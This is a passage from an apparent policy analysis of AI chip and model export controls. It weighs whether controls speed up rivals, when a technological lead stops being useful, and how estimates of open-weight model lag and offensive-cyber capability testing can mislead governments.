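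The calculation has to include later years, because controls can speed up the rival's own chip industry. Suppose that, compared with having no controls, a rival is six months behind for the first three years, then a year ahead for the next three because of the factories it built in response. Over the six years, the controls speed the rival up more than they slow it down. The case for them would then depend on the early years mattering more, for example because a government feared a war in those years.

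### The tipping point for keeping a lead

If the goal is to keep a lead, the relevant measure is the gap between each country's best models, including unreleased ones, together with a forecast of how long the rival will take to close it.

A lead has no practical value if it ends before the leader can use it. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the tank, which Britain introduced in the First World War but Germany used much more systematically in the Second. An army that takes two years to adopt new software gains little from having a better model for four months, but a developer that uses its best model for AI research can start benefiting on the first day. The tipping point, when the expected lead becomes shorter than the time the leader needs to benefit from it, therefore differs between an army and a laboratory.

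Falling training costs would threaten a lead only if extra compute stopped producing useful improvements. The evidence for this would be systems with less compute performing as well as those with more on long, competitive tasks.

Trying to keep a lead may provoke rivals to attack, a risk that the other aims mostly avoid. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to dominance in AI would invite sabotage, including cyberattacks on its data centres. They would prefer superpowers to compete in areas such as chip and drone production. If they are right, a longer lead isn't always better, and a government should weigh the risk of provoking an attack against the benefits of the control.

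### When the measurements mislead

A government that waits for a precise estimate of how far open-weight models lag before withholding a model will often act too late. If open-weight models are four months behind and testing takes two months, half of the possible delay is gone before the government knows how long the lag was. It could instead impose a short control when the model appears, with an end date that it would extend only if tests showed that no substitute existed.

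Tests that developers can train for may lead a government to drop a control too early. If the break-even delay were five months, an official who relied on the public index that put GLM-5.2 behind by 3.4 months would drop a control that CAISI's six-month estimate supports. Poor hosting can cause the opposite mistake, leading a government to keep a control that no longer withholds anything.

A sudden advance in closed models makes past lags a bad guide to the next lag. On December 1, 2026, Britain's NCSC published a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two models had solved the hardest hacking simulation AISI had built, which had no deliberately planted flaw. The four-to-seven-month estimates describe how long open-weight developers took to match earlier, weaker models,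 and those developers might need much longer to match these two. An official who relied on the old estimates might dismiss a control just when it could add the most delay.

The buffer can also be shorter than the lag suggests, because attackers can improve a published model without changing its weights. CrowdStrike's analyst described how an older model can become dangerous when combined with software that plans an attack, manages the model's memory and controls when a person steps in. Testing the model alone would miss this, so governments would have to keep testing old open-weight models with the newest attack software, including those they had already judged too weak to worry about.
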